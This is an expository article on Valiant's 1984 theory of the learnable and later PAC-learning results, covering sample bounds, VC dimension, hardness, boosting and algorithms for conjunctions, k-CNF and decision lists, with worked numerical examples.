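# The limits of efficient learning: Valiant's 1984 proposal and the results that followed

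## What Valiant asked in 1984

Computational learning theory is the part of computer science that studies what machines can learn from examples, how many examples they need and how long the computation takes. Leslie Valiant's *A Theory of the Learnable* (1984), a nine-page article in the journal Communications of the ACM, helped found the field. Valiant, a computer scientist at Harvard University, defined what it means for a machine to learn a concept in a feasible number of steps. He then proposed a research programme to find out which kinds of concept machines can learn in that sense and which they cannot.

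Valiant started from a broad notion of learning, in which a machine has learned a task if it acquired the program for it by any means other than explicit programming. He pointed out that people recognise tables and other familiar objects but find it hard to say how they do it, so nobody can write the procedure down for a machine. To get a precise theory, he narrowed the subject to recognition. A machine has learned a concept, such as "table", once it has arrived at a program that determines whether the concept is true of given data.

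Valiant modeled his work on computability theory. In 1936 Alan Turing gave a mathematical definition of mechanical calculation, which allowed mathematicians to prove that no computer can solve certain problems. Valiant wanted models of learning that would similarly define the limits of what can be learned. Valiant (2013) returned to the comparison in *Probably Approximately Correct*, contrasting Turing's definition of computation, which gave rise to modern computing, with the Turing test, an informal criterion for a thinking machine that didn't show researchers how to proceed.

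Two mathematical models of learning already existed. In E. Mark Gold's 1967 model, a learner reads an endless stream of data and succeeds if it eventually settles on a correct rule, however long that takes and even if it can never tell that it has done so. Vapnik and Chervonenkis (1971), in *On the Uniform Convergence of Relative Frequencies of Events to Their Probabilities*, worked out how many random samples are needed to bring observed frequencies close to true probabilities for a whole class of events at once, without considering computing time. According to Servedio (2025), in *The Probably Approximately Correct Learning Model in Computational Learning Theory*, Valiant's model was new in making both the amount of data and the amount of computation central.

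### The vocabulary of Boolean formulas

The concepts in Valiant's paper are Boolean functions, which take a list of true/false values and return true or false. A Boolean variable is a variable whose value is 1 (true) or 0 (false). Suppose a mail filter describes each message by three of them: x1 is 1 if the sender is unknown, x2 is 1 if the message contains a link, and x3 is 1 if it greets the recipient by name. A rule for suspicious messages might be

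x1 AND (x2 OR NOT x3).

A literal is a variable or its negation, so the literals here are x1, x2 and NOT x3. An OR of literals is a clause, and an AND of clauses is a formula in conjunctive normal form, or CNF. The mail rule is a CNF formula with two clauses, one of which happens to have a single literal. An AND of literals is a term, and an OR of terms is a formula in disjunctive normal form, or DNF. Multiplying out the mail rule gives a DNF formula for the same function:

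(x1 AND x2) OR (x1 AND NOT x3).

Every Boolean function has both a CNF and a DNF formula, but one can be far longer than the other. For example, an AND of 20 clauses, each an OR of two variables that occur nowhere else, becomes an OR of 2^20 (over a million) terms when multiplied out. A learner whose running time may grow with the size of the formula is therefore allowed far more time if this function is written in DNF than in CNF.

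A k-CNF formula has at most k literals in each clause, with no limit on the number of clauses, and a k-DNF formula has at most k literals in each term. The mail rule is a 2-CNF. A formula is monotone if it contains no negations. The mail rule is not monotone, but it would be if the third variable stood for "does not greet the recipient by name". A circuit is a network of AND, OR and NOT gates. Circuits can be much more compact than formulas because the result of one gate can feed many others, whereas a formula has to repeat a subexpression each time it uses it.

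An algorithm runs in polynomial time if its number of steps is at most some fixed power of the size of its input. For an input of size n = 100, n² steps is 10,000, while 2^n steps is about 10^30. Computer scientists treat polynomial time as the dividing line between feasible and infeasible computation, and Valiant did the same.

Valiant admitted that it was controversial whether propositional logic of this kind was rich enough to represent practical knowledge. He argued that the best-known expert systems of the day, such as DENDRAL for chemistry and MYCIN for medicine, used essentially nothing stronger. He also expected only a small part of propositional logic to be learnable, in which case a more powerful logic might not help much.

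### The learning machine

Valiant's learning machine consists of a learning protocol, which governs how information reaches the machine, and a deduction procedure, which turns that information into a recognition program. A poorly chosen protocol makes the problem either trivial or hopeless. If a teacher could send any sequence of inputs, the teacher could let one input stand for 0 and another for 1 and spell out the program in binary, which would amount to programming the machine. If the learner never saw typical cases of the concept, and the concept were true of exactly one input among 2^n, finding that input would take an exponential search or a more powerful source of help.

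His protocol lies between these extremes and offers two routines. EXAMPLES takes no input and returns a random positive example, meaning an input of which the concept is true. The examples are drawn from a distribution D, which describes how often each occurs in nature. Valiant assumed nothing about D. ORACLE takes an input that the learner chooses and returns 1 if it is a positive example and 0 if it is not. A human expert or a database of past observations could serve as the oracle. Researchers now call a request to ORACLE a membership query.

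Inputs can also have gaps. Valiant had in mind a learner with a very large number of variables, including the values of concepts it had learned earlier. Any one example would involve only a few of them. Each variable in an input can therefore be 1, 0 or undetermined, which he wrote as an asterisk. A concept is true of an incomplete input only if it is true for every way of filling in the gaps. In the mail example, the input (1, 1, *) is a positive example because an unknown sender and a link make the message suspicious, whatever the greeting. The input (1, *, *) is not a positive example, because the message might have no link and a proper greeting.

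Now for the definition. Let X be a class of programs, for instance all 2-CNF formulas. X is learnable under a given protocol if a single algorithm works for every program f in X and every distribution D over the positive examples of f. The algorithm has an adjustable parameter h, and it must run in time polynomial in h, in the size of f and in the number of variables. With probability at least 1 − 1/h it must output a program g, itself a member of X, that satisfies two conditions:

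- g never outputs 1 on an input where f does not;
- the positive examples of f that g misses have a total probability of at most 1/h under D.

With h = 100, the learner may fail altogether in up to one run in a hundred, and after a successful run it may still miss up to one positive example in a hundred. Suppose that f is the mail rule and the learner outputs g = x1 AND x2. The first condition holds because f flags every message that g flags. But g misses messages from unknown senders that have neither a link nor a greeting by name, so the second condition holds only if these make up at most 1/h of the suspicious mail that actually arrives.

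Valiant used the single parameter h to bound both the error and the probability of failure. This kept his statements short, though he noted that two independent parameters would be more precise, and the modern definition uses two, ε and δ. He also excluded false positives for convenience, because his three classes could be learned without them, and he sketched a version that allows errors of both kinds, with a second distribution over the negative examples.

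The model that textbooks now teach as Valiant's, PAC ("probably approximately correct") learning, is closer to that sketch. In *What is Learnable in Valiant's Theory of the Learnable?*, Hanneke and Velegkas (2026) stress that a PAC learner sees both positive and negative examples and may err on both sides, while the 1984 learner sees only positive examples, may use ORACLE and must not produce false positives. They also worked out which classes are learnable in the original model, using a criterion based on how small a record of examples and queries can certify a positive sample. By that criterion, the 1984 notion is strictly more demanding than PAC learning and strictly less demanding than the same model without ORACLE.

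Valiant drew a philosophical conclusion from the role of D. Because teacher and learner need to agree only on nearly all the inputs that occur naturally, he argued, two people who share a concept may disagree wildly about bizarre cases, and thought experiments about such cases may be meaningless. This conclusion fits the two-sided version better than his own definition, under which a false positive disqualifies g even on an input that never occurs in nature.

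### Marbles in an urn

Valiant used an argument about an urn to explain why a modest number of random examples should be enough even when nobody knows the distribution. The urn holds a vast number of marbles, and someone draws a few at random to find out what types it contains. If every marble is of a different type, the sample gives almost no information about the rest. Suppose instead that there are only S types, in unknown proportions, and that it is enough to find the types that account for all but 1 percent of the marbles.

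L(h, S) is the smallest number of independent trials, each with at least a 1/h chance of success, for which the probability of fewer than S successes is below 1/h. Here a trial is a draw, and a success is a marble of a type not seen before. If, after L(100, S) draws, the unseen types still make up at least 1 percent of the urn, then every draw had at least a 1 percent chance of turning up a new type. But there were fewer than S successes, since at least one of the S types is still missing. By the definition of L, the probability of this is below 1 percent. Which marbles count as new depends on the earlier draws, but the argument still holds because the chance of drawing a new type never fell below 1 percent.

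Valiant then proved that

L(h, S) ≤ 2h(S + ln h),

where ln is the natural logarithm. For h = 100 and 10 types of marble this gives 200 × (10 + 4.605), so about 2,921 draws suffice. With 20 types the figure is about 4,921. The proof takes a few lines. A standard inequality of probability theory, the Chernoff bound, limits the chance of S or fewer successes in m = 2h(S + ln h) trials to e^(−S − 2 ln h) × (2(1 + (ln h)/S))^S. The second factor is at most 2^S × h, because (1 + (ln h)/S)^S is at most e^(ln h) = h. The product is therefore at most (2/e)^S × 1/h, which is less than 1/h.

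The bound does not depend on the proportions of the types, so the learner can handle any distribution. To apply the bound to concepts, suppose that a learner's current hypothesis can need at most S corrections, and that every positive example it misses triggers one. After L(h, S) examples, the hypothesis will, with probability above 1 − 1/h, miss at most a fraction 1/h of the positive examples. Valiant also used the bound to show that a learner can find nearly all the variables that matter in natural examples with a number of draws that depends on how many such variables there are, not on the total number of variables. He needed this result because his learner has an enormous number of variables.

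### How much a learner can pick up at once

Valiant proved that three classes are learnable. For any fixed k, a machine can learn k-CNF formulas from EXAMPLES alone. It can learn monotone DNF formulas from EXAMPLES and ORACLE. For formulas in which each variable occurs only once, it needs no random examples, but it does need oracles that answer more elaborate questions than ORACLE does. Valiant did not claim that these stronger oracles were reasonable.

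He suspected that not much more than this might be learnable, and to show what that would mean for teaching, he imagined a robot that has discovered how to recognise elephants. If its recognition program is a k-CNF formula, it can teach other robots just by calling out "elephant" whenever one appears. If the program belongs to no learnable class, calling out will not be enough. The robot will first have to teach concepts simple enough to learn from examples, such as "trunk" and "tusk", and then teach "elephant" in terms of them. Someone has to find these intermediate concepts, name them and put them in the right order, which is much of what a programmer does. A theory of the learnable would then measure the "maximum granularity of the single concepts that can be acquired without programming", in Valiant's words. He called identifying such limits a major goal of his proposed work.

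The argument is conditional, and in 1984 there was little evidence for the condition. Valiant had found algorithms for three classes but not for several others, and failure to find an algorithm is weak evidence that none exists. His other evidence was an informal argument from cryptography that no machine can learn all small circuits. The granularity of learning could therefore lie anywhere in the very wide gap between k-CNF formulas and circuits.

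### The questions he left

Most of Valiant's open questions concern this gap. He knew of no polynomial-time procedure for learning CNF formulas without a bound on clause length, even with ORACLE, and found the problem "tantalizing because of its apparent simplicity". He also asked whether monotone DNF formulas are learnable from EXAMPLES alone, and thought a positive answer would be especially significant. People find DNF formulas easy to understand, so he expected any practical learning system to have to handle them. His 1985 follow-up, *Learning Disjunction of Conjunctions*, added that DNF was also of interest because it might lie close to the limit of what is learnable, since there was circumstantial evidence that significantly larger classes are not.

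When the learner has only random examples, learning general DNF formulas is no harder than learning monotone ones. *Recent Results on Boolean Concept Learning*, a survey by Kearns, Li and colleagues including Valiant, explains why. For every variable, the learner adds a new one that always has the opposite value. Any DNF formula over the old variables is then a monotone DNF formula over the doubled set. A monotone DNF learner that succeeds under every distribution also succeeds on these inputs, even though their variables always come in opposite pairs.

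Learning DNF formulas from random examples was still open when they wrote. The best current evidence suggests that it is infeasible. *Hardness of Learning Juntas and Decision Trees from Subexponential LWE* (2026) proves that no polynomial-time algorithm can do it, whatever form its answer takes and even if the terms are very short. The proof depends on an unproved assumption about the difficulty of "learning with errors", the problem of solving linear equations with small random errors added. By the doubling trick, the same assumption implies that the answer to Valiant's question about monotone DNF is no. His CNF question is different because he allowed the learner to use ORACLE.

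He also asked the more general question of whether the learnable classes extend significantly beyond his three. This question has lasted longer than his more specific ones. In his 2013 book, in a passage Servedio quotes, Valiant ranked "determining the most expressive classes of functions for which learning is still possible" among the most fundamental problems of learning theory.

He also wanted proofs that some classes are not learnable, to replace his informal argument about circuits. Oded Goldreich, Shafi Goldwasser and Silvio Micali had just given one, but it assumed that no fast algorithm can factor large integers. Finally, Valiant asked whether all interesting classes would be learnable if P equalled NP, that is, if machines could solve in polynomial time every problem whose solutions they can check in polynomial time. Kearns and colleagues answered that every reasonable class would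 be. Nobody has proved that P and NP differ, so every proof that such a class is not learnable has to start from an unproved assumption.

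## What efficient learning means, and why data alone is not enough

Researchers have kept Valiant's question but changed his definition. In the modern version, the learner knows a concept class C, a set of yes/no functions on n-bit inputs, and has to learn one member of it, the target f. Each example consists of an input x, drawn at random from a probability distribution D that the learner does not know, and its correct label f(x). After seeing some examples, the learner outputs a rule h, its hypothesis. The error of h is the probability that h and f disagree on a fresh input from D.

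An algorithm learns C efficiently if the following holds for every target f in C, every distribution D and every ε and δ between 0 and 1:

- with probability at least 1 − δ, the algorithm outputs a hypothesis with error at most ε;
- its running time is polynomial in n, 1/ε, 1/δ and s, where s is the size of the target (for a DNF formula, the number of terms);
- evaluating the hypothesis on any input also takes only polynomial time.

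The learner needs the tolerance ε because some inputs are so rare that no feasible sample will contain them, and the tolerance δ because any sample may be unrepresentative through bad luck. The definition also measures error under the same distribution that supplied the examples. Servedio illustrates this with an animal that has learned which plants are good to eat in the savannah, but whose knowledge may be useless in a rain forest.

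Making δ smaller takes little extra data or computation, so most theorems don't mention it. A learner that succeeds nine times in ten can run about log(1/δ) times on fresh data, test each resulting hypothesis on further examples and keep the best one.

The definition needs the time limit on evaluating h. Without it, a learner could output its raw examples together with an instruction to search for a rule in C that fits them and then apply that rule. The search would happen only when h is evaluated, and every concept class would be efficiently learnable, as *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs from NP-hardness* (Blanc, Koch and colleagues, 2025) points out.

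The modern definition changes Valiant's by adding negative examples, allowing errors in both directions, dropping ORACLE, requiring fully specified inputs, and letting h fall outside C.

Researchers call a learner proper if it always answers with a member of C, and improper if it may use any quickly evaluated rule. This difference can determine whether a class is efficiently learnable. A halfspace is a rule that outputs 1 when a weighted sum of the input bits passes a threshold. Leonard Pitt and Valiant proved that no efficient proper learner exists for halfspaces with only 0 and 1 as weights unless RP = NP, which would mean that fast algorithms that make random choices can solve every problem in NP. But a learner that may answer with arbitrary weights can learn the same class efficiently.

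The definition is distribution-free, since the learner must succeed whatever D is. In distribution-specific learning, the learner only has to succeed under one known distribution, often the uniform one, in which all 2^n inputs are equally likely. This is easier, so an algorithm for the distribution-free problem also solves the distribution-specific one, and a proof that learning is hard under the uniform distribution also shows that distribution-free learning is hard. Similarly, proper learning is at least as hard as improper learning, so the most useful algorithms are proper and the most informative hardness results rule out improper learners too.

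### How many examples are enough

Suppose that the learner chooses its hypothesis from a finite set H that contains the target, and always finds a member of H that agrees with every example it has seen. Anselm Blumer, Andrzej Ehrenfeucht, David Haussler and Manfred Warmuth showed in 1987 that

m = (1/ε)(ln |H| + ln(1/δ))

examples are then enough, where |H| is the number of rules in H.

To prove this, call a rule in H bad if its error is more than ε. A given bad rule agrees with one random example with probability less than 1 − ε. The examples are independent, so it agrees with all m of them with probability less than (1 − ε)^m, which is at most e^(−εm). The probability that at least one bad rule agrees with the whole sample is at most the sum of their separate probabilities (this is called a union bound). There are at most |H| bad rules, so that sum is less than |H| × e^(−εm), which equals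 δ with m as above. So with probability at least 1 − δ, every rule in H that fits the data has error at most ε, and the learner can pick any of them.

For example, let C be the class of conjunctions (ANDs of literals) over 100 variables, and let H be the same class. Each variable can appear as it is, appear negated or be absent, which gives 3^100 conjunctions, or about 5 × 10^47. The logarithm of this number is only about 109.9. For ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.01, the bound is

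m = 20 × (109.9 + 4.6) ≈ 2,290.

2,290 examples suffice for 95 percent accuracy, although there are more than 10^30 possible inputs and the learner does not know which are common. Reducing the chance of failure from one in a hundred to one in a million takes only about 184 more examples, but halving the allowed error ε doubles the number of examples needed.

The bound depends on the logarithm of |H| because each example removes, on average, a fixed fraction of the remaining bad rules. Since ln |H| is proportional to the number of bits needed to write down one rule in H, a learner needs roughly 1/ε examples for each bit.

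### VC dimension

Counting the rules in a class does not work for an infinite class, such as halfspaces over real numbers, and it can overstate how hard a finite class is to learn. A better measure, the VC dimension, comes from a 1971 paper by Vapnik and Chervonenkis. A class shatters a set of inputs if, for every way of labelling those inputs with 0s and 1s, some rule in the class produces that labelling. Its VC dimension is the size of the largest set it shatters.

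The class of conjunctions over 100 variables has a VC dimension between 100 and 158. It shatters the 100 inputs that each have a 0 in exactly one position and 1s everywhere else. For any labelling of these inputs, the AND of the variables that are 0 in the inputs labelled 0 produces that labelling. An input labelled 0 makes one of these variables false, so the conjunction rejects it, while an input labelled 1 makes them all true, so the conjunction accepts it. The VC dimension is at most 158 because shattering 159 inputs would take at least 2^159 different functions, which is more than the roughly 3^100 in the class.

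With unlimited computing time, a learner needs (d + ln(1/δ))/ε examples, up to a constant factor, where d is the VC dimension. The number grows with d because D may be concentrated on d shattered inputs. The labels of the inputs already seen then give no information about the labels of the others, so the learner has to see most of the d inputs.

Picking an arbitrary consistent rule, as in the proof above, can need more examples than this optimum by a factor of about log(1/ε). According to *Majority-of-Three* (Aden-Ali, Høgsgaard and colleagues, 2024), whether any learner could do better was a major open problem for decades, until Steve Hanneke solved it with an algorithm that takes a majority vote among many consistent rules, each fitted to a carefully chosen part of the data. These factors do not affect whether learning is feasible, since they are all polynomial.

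### Circuits need few examples and a great deal of time

For circuits, the most general class that Valiant considered, the bound on m grows only polynomially with the number of inputs and gates. To specify a circuit with 100 inputs and 1,000 gates, we give each gate's type (AND, OR or NOT) and the one or two places its inputs come from. There are 1,100 possible places, so there are at most 3 × 1,100² choices for each gate, or about 3.6 million. With 1,000 gates, there are at most about 10^6,560 circuits. The natural logarithm of that number is about 15,100, so for ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.01, about 302,000 examples are enough.

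A learner with unlimited time could therefore learn every small circuit. It would collect its 302,000 examples, go through the circuits one by one and output the first that fits. But no computer could go through 10^6,560 circuits. Nearly every sample of 302,000 examples determines the target accurately enough, so if small circuits are not learnable, it is because no algorithm can extract the answer from the data in a reasonable time.

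Valiant's question is thus about computation, and most of the results that follow from it concern classes for which data is plentiful but no fast algorithm is known. Extra data can sometimes reduce the time needed, however, as in a class built by Blanc and colleagues. The class uses satisfiability, the problem of finding values for a formula's variables that make the formula true, which is one of the hardest problems in NP. Each concept belongs to one formula φ, and each input consists of a formula and a position i. If the formula is φ, the concept's value is the i-th bit of an encoding of φ's first solution. The encoding uses an error-correcting code, so the whole solution can be recovered when some of the encoded bits are missing. On all other inputs the value is 0.

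The VC dimension of this class is 1, so a few examples are enough for a learner with unlimited time. One example with the label 1 reveals φ, which the learner can then solve by brute force to work out every other label. A fast learner cannot do this if satisfiability is hard, but given a number of examples proportional to n, it can read the bits of the solution off the labels without solving φ. Blanc and colleagues proved that, unless RP = NP, no polynomial-time learner can learn this class from only about log n examples, whatever form its hypothesis takes.

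They also proved a stronger result, that any learner with too few examples needs exponential time. This proof assumed the randomized exponential time hypothesis, which says that satisfiability takes exponential time even for randomized algorithms. That hypothesis is false, because OpenAI and Anthropic refuted the exponential time hypothesis in 2026, as Aaronson (2026) notes in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*. The result that assumes only RP ≠ NP is unaffected.

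### What would follow if P equalled NP

Valiant asked whether all interesting classes would be learnable if P equalled NP. According to Blanc and colleagues, he and Pitt observed in 1988 that almost every commonly studied class would be efficiently learnable if RP = NP, which P = NP implies. This follows from the consistent-hypothesis bound.

Deciding whether some circuit with at most s gates agrees with a whole sample of labelled inputs is a problem in NP, because a computer can quickly check any proposed circuit against the examples. If P equalled NP, a polynomial-time algorithm could solve this problem, and a learner could use it to find such a circuit one bit at a time. The learner would ask whether a fitting circuit exists whose description starts with 0, keep the 0 if the answer is yes and write 1 otherwise, then repeat this for each later bit. The bound shows that a polynomial number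 of examples makes a consistent hypothesis accurate. The same argument applies to every class whose members have short descriptions that a computer can quickly recognise and evaluate, and the resulting learner is also proper.

By the same argument, an unconditional proof that a class of small circuits has no efficient learner would also prove P ≠ NP. Nobody had published a proof of P ≠ NP by late November 2026, so any such negative result has to rest on an unproved assumption at least as strong as P ≠ NP. Aaronson, a complexity theorist, put his confidence in P ≠ NP at 96 percent at that time. He had lowered it from 97 to 95 after the exponential time hypothesis was refuted, then raised it by a point when Anthropic and OpenAI proved an algebraic counterpart of P ≠ NP that Valiant had conjectured in the 1970s.

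Ideally, P ≠ NP, or the slightly stronger RP ≠ NP, would also be enough to prove that learning is hard. For proper learning it often is. For improper learning, Benny Applebaum, Boaz Barak and David Xiao found in 2008 that the usual kinds of proof cannot work unless the polynomial hierarchy, an infinite tower of complexity classes built on top of NP, collapses to a finite height, which most complexity theorists do not believe it does. Blanc and colleagues avoided this obstacle only by restricting the number of examples. They showed that RP = NP if and only if a polynomial-time algorithm can learn every class in a very broad family from a number of examples proportional to its VC dimension. Their lower bound does not apply to learners allowed more examples, and such a learner succeeds on the class they used.

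NP problems may be hard in the worst case but easy on typical instances. *Theory and Applications of Probabilistic Kolmogorov Complexity* (2022) reports that, in that case, an efficient algorithm could learn all small circuits as long as the examples came from a samplable distribution, meaning one that some fast program can generate. The paper leaves open whether the same is true for arbitrary distributions. Efficient learning might therefore still be possible if NP problems are hard only in rare cases, which is one reason hardness results for improper learners usually assume that some problem is hard on average.

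### Doing slightly better than chance

So far the learner has had to reach any accuracy the user asks for. In the late 1980s, Michael Kearns and Valiant defined a much weaker goal. A weak learner only has to output a hypothesis with error at most 1/2 − 1/p(n, s), for some fixed polynomial p, under every distribution. Random guessing has error 1/2, so a weak learner needs only a small advantage over that, such as 51 percent accuracy.

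A learner needs very little evidence to gain an advantage this small. In the setting of the bound above, if H contains many rules, one may fit the sample by accident. Since m inputs can be labelled in 2^m ways, 2^m rules may be enough to fit any labels. In *On Weak Learning*, Helmbold and Warmuth (1992) proved that choosing a rule that fits the sample still gives a weak advantage when H has only a small fraction fewer than 2^m rules. They also gave an example with roughly twice 2^m rules in which it gives none.

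Kearns and Valiant asked whether every weakly learnable class is also learnable in the full sense. *The Strength of Weak Learnability* (Schapire, 1990) proved that it is. Running the weak learner many times and taking a vote fails if the learner makes the same mistakes each time. Schapire's method, now known as boosting, changes the distribution between runs so that the weak learner cannot repeat its mistakes.

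One step of the method uses three hypotheses. Say that the weak learner always achieves an error of β.

1. Run it on the original distribution D to get h1.
2. Run it on a new distribution, made by flipping a fair coin for each example. On heads, draw examples from D until h1 gets one right, and pass that one on. On tails, draw until h1 gets one wrong. Under this distribution h1 is right exactly half the time, so it is of no help, and the weak learner has to find something new. The result is h2.
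3. Run it on only those examples from D on which h1 and h2 disagree, to get h3.

The combined hypothesis is the majority vote of the three. For example, with 1,000 equally likely inputs and β = 0.4, h1 is wrong on 400 inputs and right on 600. The second distribution gives each of these two groups half the weight. If h2 is wrong on 40 percent of each group, then h1 and h2 are both wrong on 160 inputs, and so is the vote. They disagree on 240 inputs from each group, 480 in all, and h3 decides these, getting 40 percent of them, or 192, wrong. The vote makes 160 + 192 = 352 mistakes in total, so the error falls from 0.4 to 0.352.

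The total does not depend on where h2's mistakes fall. If h2 is wrong on 60 percent of the inputs that h1 gets wrong and on 20 percent of the others, both are wrong on 240 inputs. They disagree on 160 + 120 = 280 inputs, and h3 gets 112 of those wrong, so the total is again 352.

In general, let w be the probability that h1 and h2 are both wrong, and r the probability that only h2 is wrong. Since h2 has error β under the second distribution,

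w/(2β) + r/(2(1 − β)) = β.

The vote is wrong with probability w + β(β − w + r). Substituting for r from the equation above cancels every term with w and leaves 3β² − 2β³. This is also the probability that at least two of three independent hypotheses, each with error β, are wrong. Real hypotheses are rarely independent, but changing the distribution gives the same error without that assumption.

The whole procedure is itself a better learner, so the same step can be applied to it again. Starting from 0.4, the error falls to 0.352, 0.284, 0.197, 0.101, 0.028 and 0.002 over six levels, which take up to 3^6 = 729 runs of the weak learner. If h1 is already very accurate, the second distribution takes a long time to produce because h1 rarely makes mistakes, so Schapire's algorithm returns h1 when its error is low enough. He showed that the whole process takes polynomial time and that the size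 of the final hypothesis grows only with a power of log(1/ε).

That last fact limits what is learnable. If D is uniform over all 2^n inputs, a hypothesis with error below 1/2^n makes no mistakes. Its size is still polynomial in n, because log(1/ε) is only about n. So if a class is efficiently learnable, each of its functions has a small circuit. Schapire concluded that functions that are hard to compute are also hard to learn. The limits of learning are therefore in doubt only for classes of functions that have small circuits.

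### Why hardness results rule out any advantage

Boosting also strengthens negative results. If no efficient algorithm can learn a class to 99.9 percent accuracy under every distribution, then none can reliably reach even 51 percent under every distribution, because boosting would turn a 51 percent learner into a 99.9 percent one. A proof that a class is hard for distribution-free improper learning might as well aim for the strongest conclusion, that under some distribution no fast learner can distinguish the labels from coin flips. Cryptography tends to provide this kind of result, since a good cipher is meant to leave an eavesdropper with no advantage over guessing.

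Current papers still state their results in this form. For example, *Fitting and Learning Basis-Restricted Propositional Formulas* (2026) counts a class as predictable if a learner's predictions are wrong with probability at most 1/2 − 1/p(s, n). Under cryptographic assumptions, it shows that formulas built from AND, OR and NOT fail to meet even this standard, including when the learner can request labels for inputs it chooses.

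Helmbold and Warmuth used boosting to specify more exactly what computation learning requires. They considered a procedure that reports whether some function in the class fits a given sample, without having to find that function. The procedure may use random choices. It must, with probability at least one half, accept any sample that fits, and it must always reject at least some of the samples that do not. For classes whose VC dimension is polynomial, they proved that an efficient learner exists if and only if an efficient procedure of this kind exists. Their proof turns a single yes/no answer into a prediction slightly better than chance, and boosting then combines such predictions into an accurate one.

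Boosting needs a weak learner that works under every distribution, because it runs the learner on distributions it constructs. If the weak learner is only guaranteed to work under one fixed distribution, boosting doesn't work and the theorem fails. Kearns and Valiant showed this with monotone functions under the uniform distribution. A monotone function never changes from 1 to 0 when an input bit changes from 0 to 1. A learner can always do slightly better than chance on such a function by answering with either a constant or the value of a single variable.

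High accuracy is not feasible, however. Suppose f has 100 variables and is 1 on inputs with more than 50 ones and 0 on inputs with fewer. On each input with exactly 50 ones, a single coin flip fixes the value of f. Every such function is monotone. About 8 percent of all inputs, or some 10^29, have exactly 50 ones, and seeing the labels of some gives no information about the others. No learner with a feasible number of examples can expect an error below about 4 percent. This result needs no unproved assumption because the limit comes from insufficient data. Ryan O'Donnell and Karl Wimmer later found the best advantage that a polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee for all monotone functions under the uniform distribution. According to Servedio, it is proportional to log(n)/√n, so it shrinks towards zero as the number of variables grows.

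## Classes that can be learned from random examples

The consistent-hypothesis bound implies that, if a class is not too large, a learner only has to find, in polynomial time, some rule in it that agrees with the whole sample. Researchers know how to do this for only a few kinds of rule, using four methods: eliminating whatever the data contradict, building a rule greedily, solving linear equations, and solving linear inequalities. Creating new variables from old ones extends each method to larger classes. All the resulting algorithms work with random examples alone, drawn from any distribution.

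### Elimination

The simplest learning algorithm is the one for conjunctions. It starts with the AND of every literal, which no input satisfies. It then removes every literal that is false on any positive example, since such a literal cannot be part of the target.

Suppose that there are four bits and the target is x1 AND x2. The learner starts with eight literals, and the positive examples have these effects:

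- 1100 strikes out NOT x1, NOT x2, x3 and x4, which leaves x1, x2, NOT x3 and NOT x4.
- 1110 strikes out NOT x3.
- 1101 strikes out NOT x4, which leaves x1 AND x2.

If the sample had not included 1101, the learner would have answered x1 AND x2 AND NOT x4. This answer is wrong only on 1101 and 1111, and if those inputs were common, the sample would probably have included one of them.

The learner never strikes out a literal of the target, so its hypothesis rejects every input that the target rejects. The hypothesis therefore agrees with the negative examples too, although the learner ignored them, and the consistent-hypothesis bound applies. The 2,290 examples calculated earlier for conjunctions over 100 variables are enough for this fast learner as well. A learner for ORs of literals instead uses the negative examples, striking out literals that are true on them.

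### New variables from old ones

Elimination can also learn k-CNF formulas if the learner treats every clause of at most k literals as a variable. In the mail rule, x1 AND (x2 OR NOT x3), let y stand for the clause x2 OR NOT x3. The rule becomes x1 AND y, which is a conjunction. The learner doesn't know in advance which clauses matter, so it computes the value of every short clause on every example and runs elimination on the results. When it sees a suspicious message from an unknown sender that contains a link, it strikes out the clause NOT x1 OR NOT x2. Researchers call this feature expansion.

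The new variables are far from independent, since every clause that contains x2 is 1 whenever x2 is 1. This dependence is not a problem for a learner that works under every distribution. The same was true of the doubled variables for monotone DNF formulas.

Valiant used this method for his 1984 theorem on k-CNF formulas and analysed it with the urn argument. Every positive example that the current hypothesis misses strikes out at least one clause, so the number of corrections is at most the number of clauses, which he bounded by (2n)^(k+1). With 20 variables and k = 2 this is 40³ = 64,000. For 5 percent error and a 5 percent chance of failure, his formula 2h(S + ln h) gives

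40 × (64,000 + 3.0) ≈ 2.56 million examples.

The consistent-hypothesis bound gives a much smaller number. There are 40 literals, so there are at most 40 + 40² = 1,640 clauses with one or two of them. A hypothesis is a selection of these clauses, so there are at most 2^1640 hypotheses, and the natural logarithm of that number is about 1,137. The bound is therefore

20 × (1,137 + 3.0) ≈ 22,800 examples,

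which is about 112 times smaller. Most of the difference comes from Valiant's generous count of clauses. With 1,640 in place of 64,000, his own formula gives about 65,700, and the newer argument accounts for the remaining factor of about three. Even 1,640 is too high, because it counts x1 OR x2 and x2 OR x1 separately. Counting each pair once halves the bound again, to about 11,400. Valiant only needed a polynomial, so he had no reason to count carefully.

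Reversing the roles of positive and negative examples lets the k-CNF algorithm learn k-DNF formulas. Without that change, the algorithm also learns DNF formulas with at most k terms, since each one multiplies out into a k-CNF formula. Its answer is then a k-CNF formula rather than a DNF formula with at most k terms.

### Greedy search

Rivest (1987), in *Learning Decision Lists*, introduced a class that contains both the k-CNF and the k-DNF formulas. A decision list is a chain of "if ... otherwise" rules, and the first condition that holds determines the output. For example, this list computes the mail rule:

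- if the sender is known, output 0;
- otherwise, if there is a link, output 1;
- otherwise, if the message greets the recipient by name, output 0;
- otherwise, output 1.

In a k-decision list, each condition is an AND of at most k literals. Any k-DNF formula can be written as such a list by using each term as a condition with output 1 and ending with "otherwise, output 0". Swapping the 0s and 1s in a list's outputs negates its function. Every k-CNF formula is the negation of a k-DNF formula, so k-decision lists can represent k-CNF formulas too.

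Rivest's algorithm builds the list from the top:

1. Find a condition such that all the remaining examples that satisfy it have the same label, and at least one example does satisfy it.
2. Add this condition to the list, with that label as its output.
3. Delete the examples that satisfy it, and start again with the rest.

Suppose that the mail sample consists of 111 and 100 with label 1, and 101, 011 and 000 with label 0. The learner can't start with x1, because it covers examples with both labels. NOT x1 covers 011 and 000, which both have label 0, so the first rule is "if NOT x1, output 0". Of the other three examples, x2 covers only 111, which gives the rule "if x2, output 1". Next, x3 covers only 101, which gives "if x3, output 0". The one example left, 100, has label 1, so the learner ends the list with "output 1" and has reconstructed the list above.

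The learner never has to undo a choice, because if some k-decision list fits the whole sample, it also fits whatever is left after a deletion. All the remaining examples that satisfy the first condition in that list met by any of them must have the same label, so step 1 always finds a condition.

Decision lists need more data than conjunctions because there are many more of them. For 100 variables, single-literal conditions, ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.01, Rivest's count of possible lists gives a figure of about 21,900 examples, compared with 2,290 for conjunctions. The algorithm may return a longer list than necessary, and Rivest noted that finding the shortest list that fits a sample is NP-hard.

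### Decision trees and their rank

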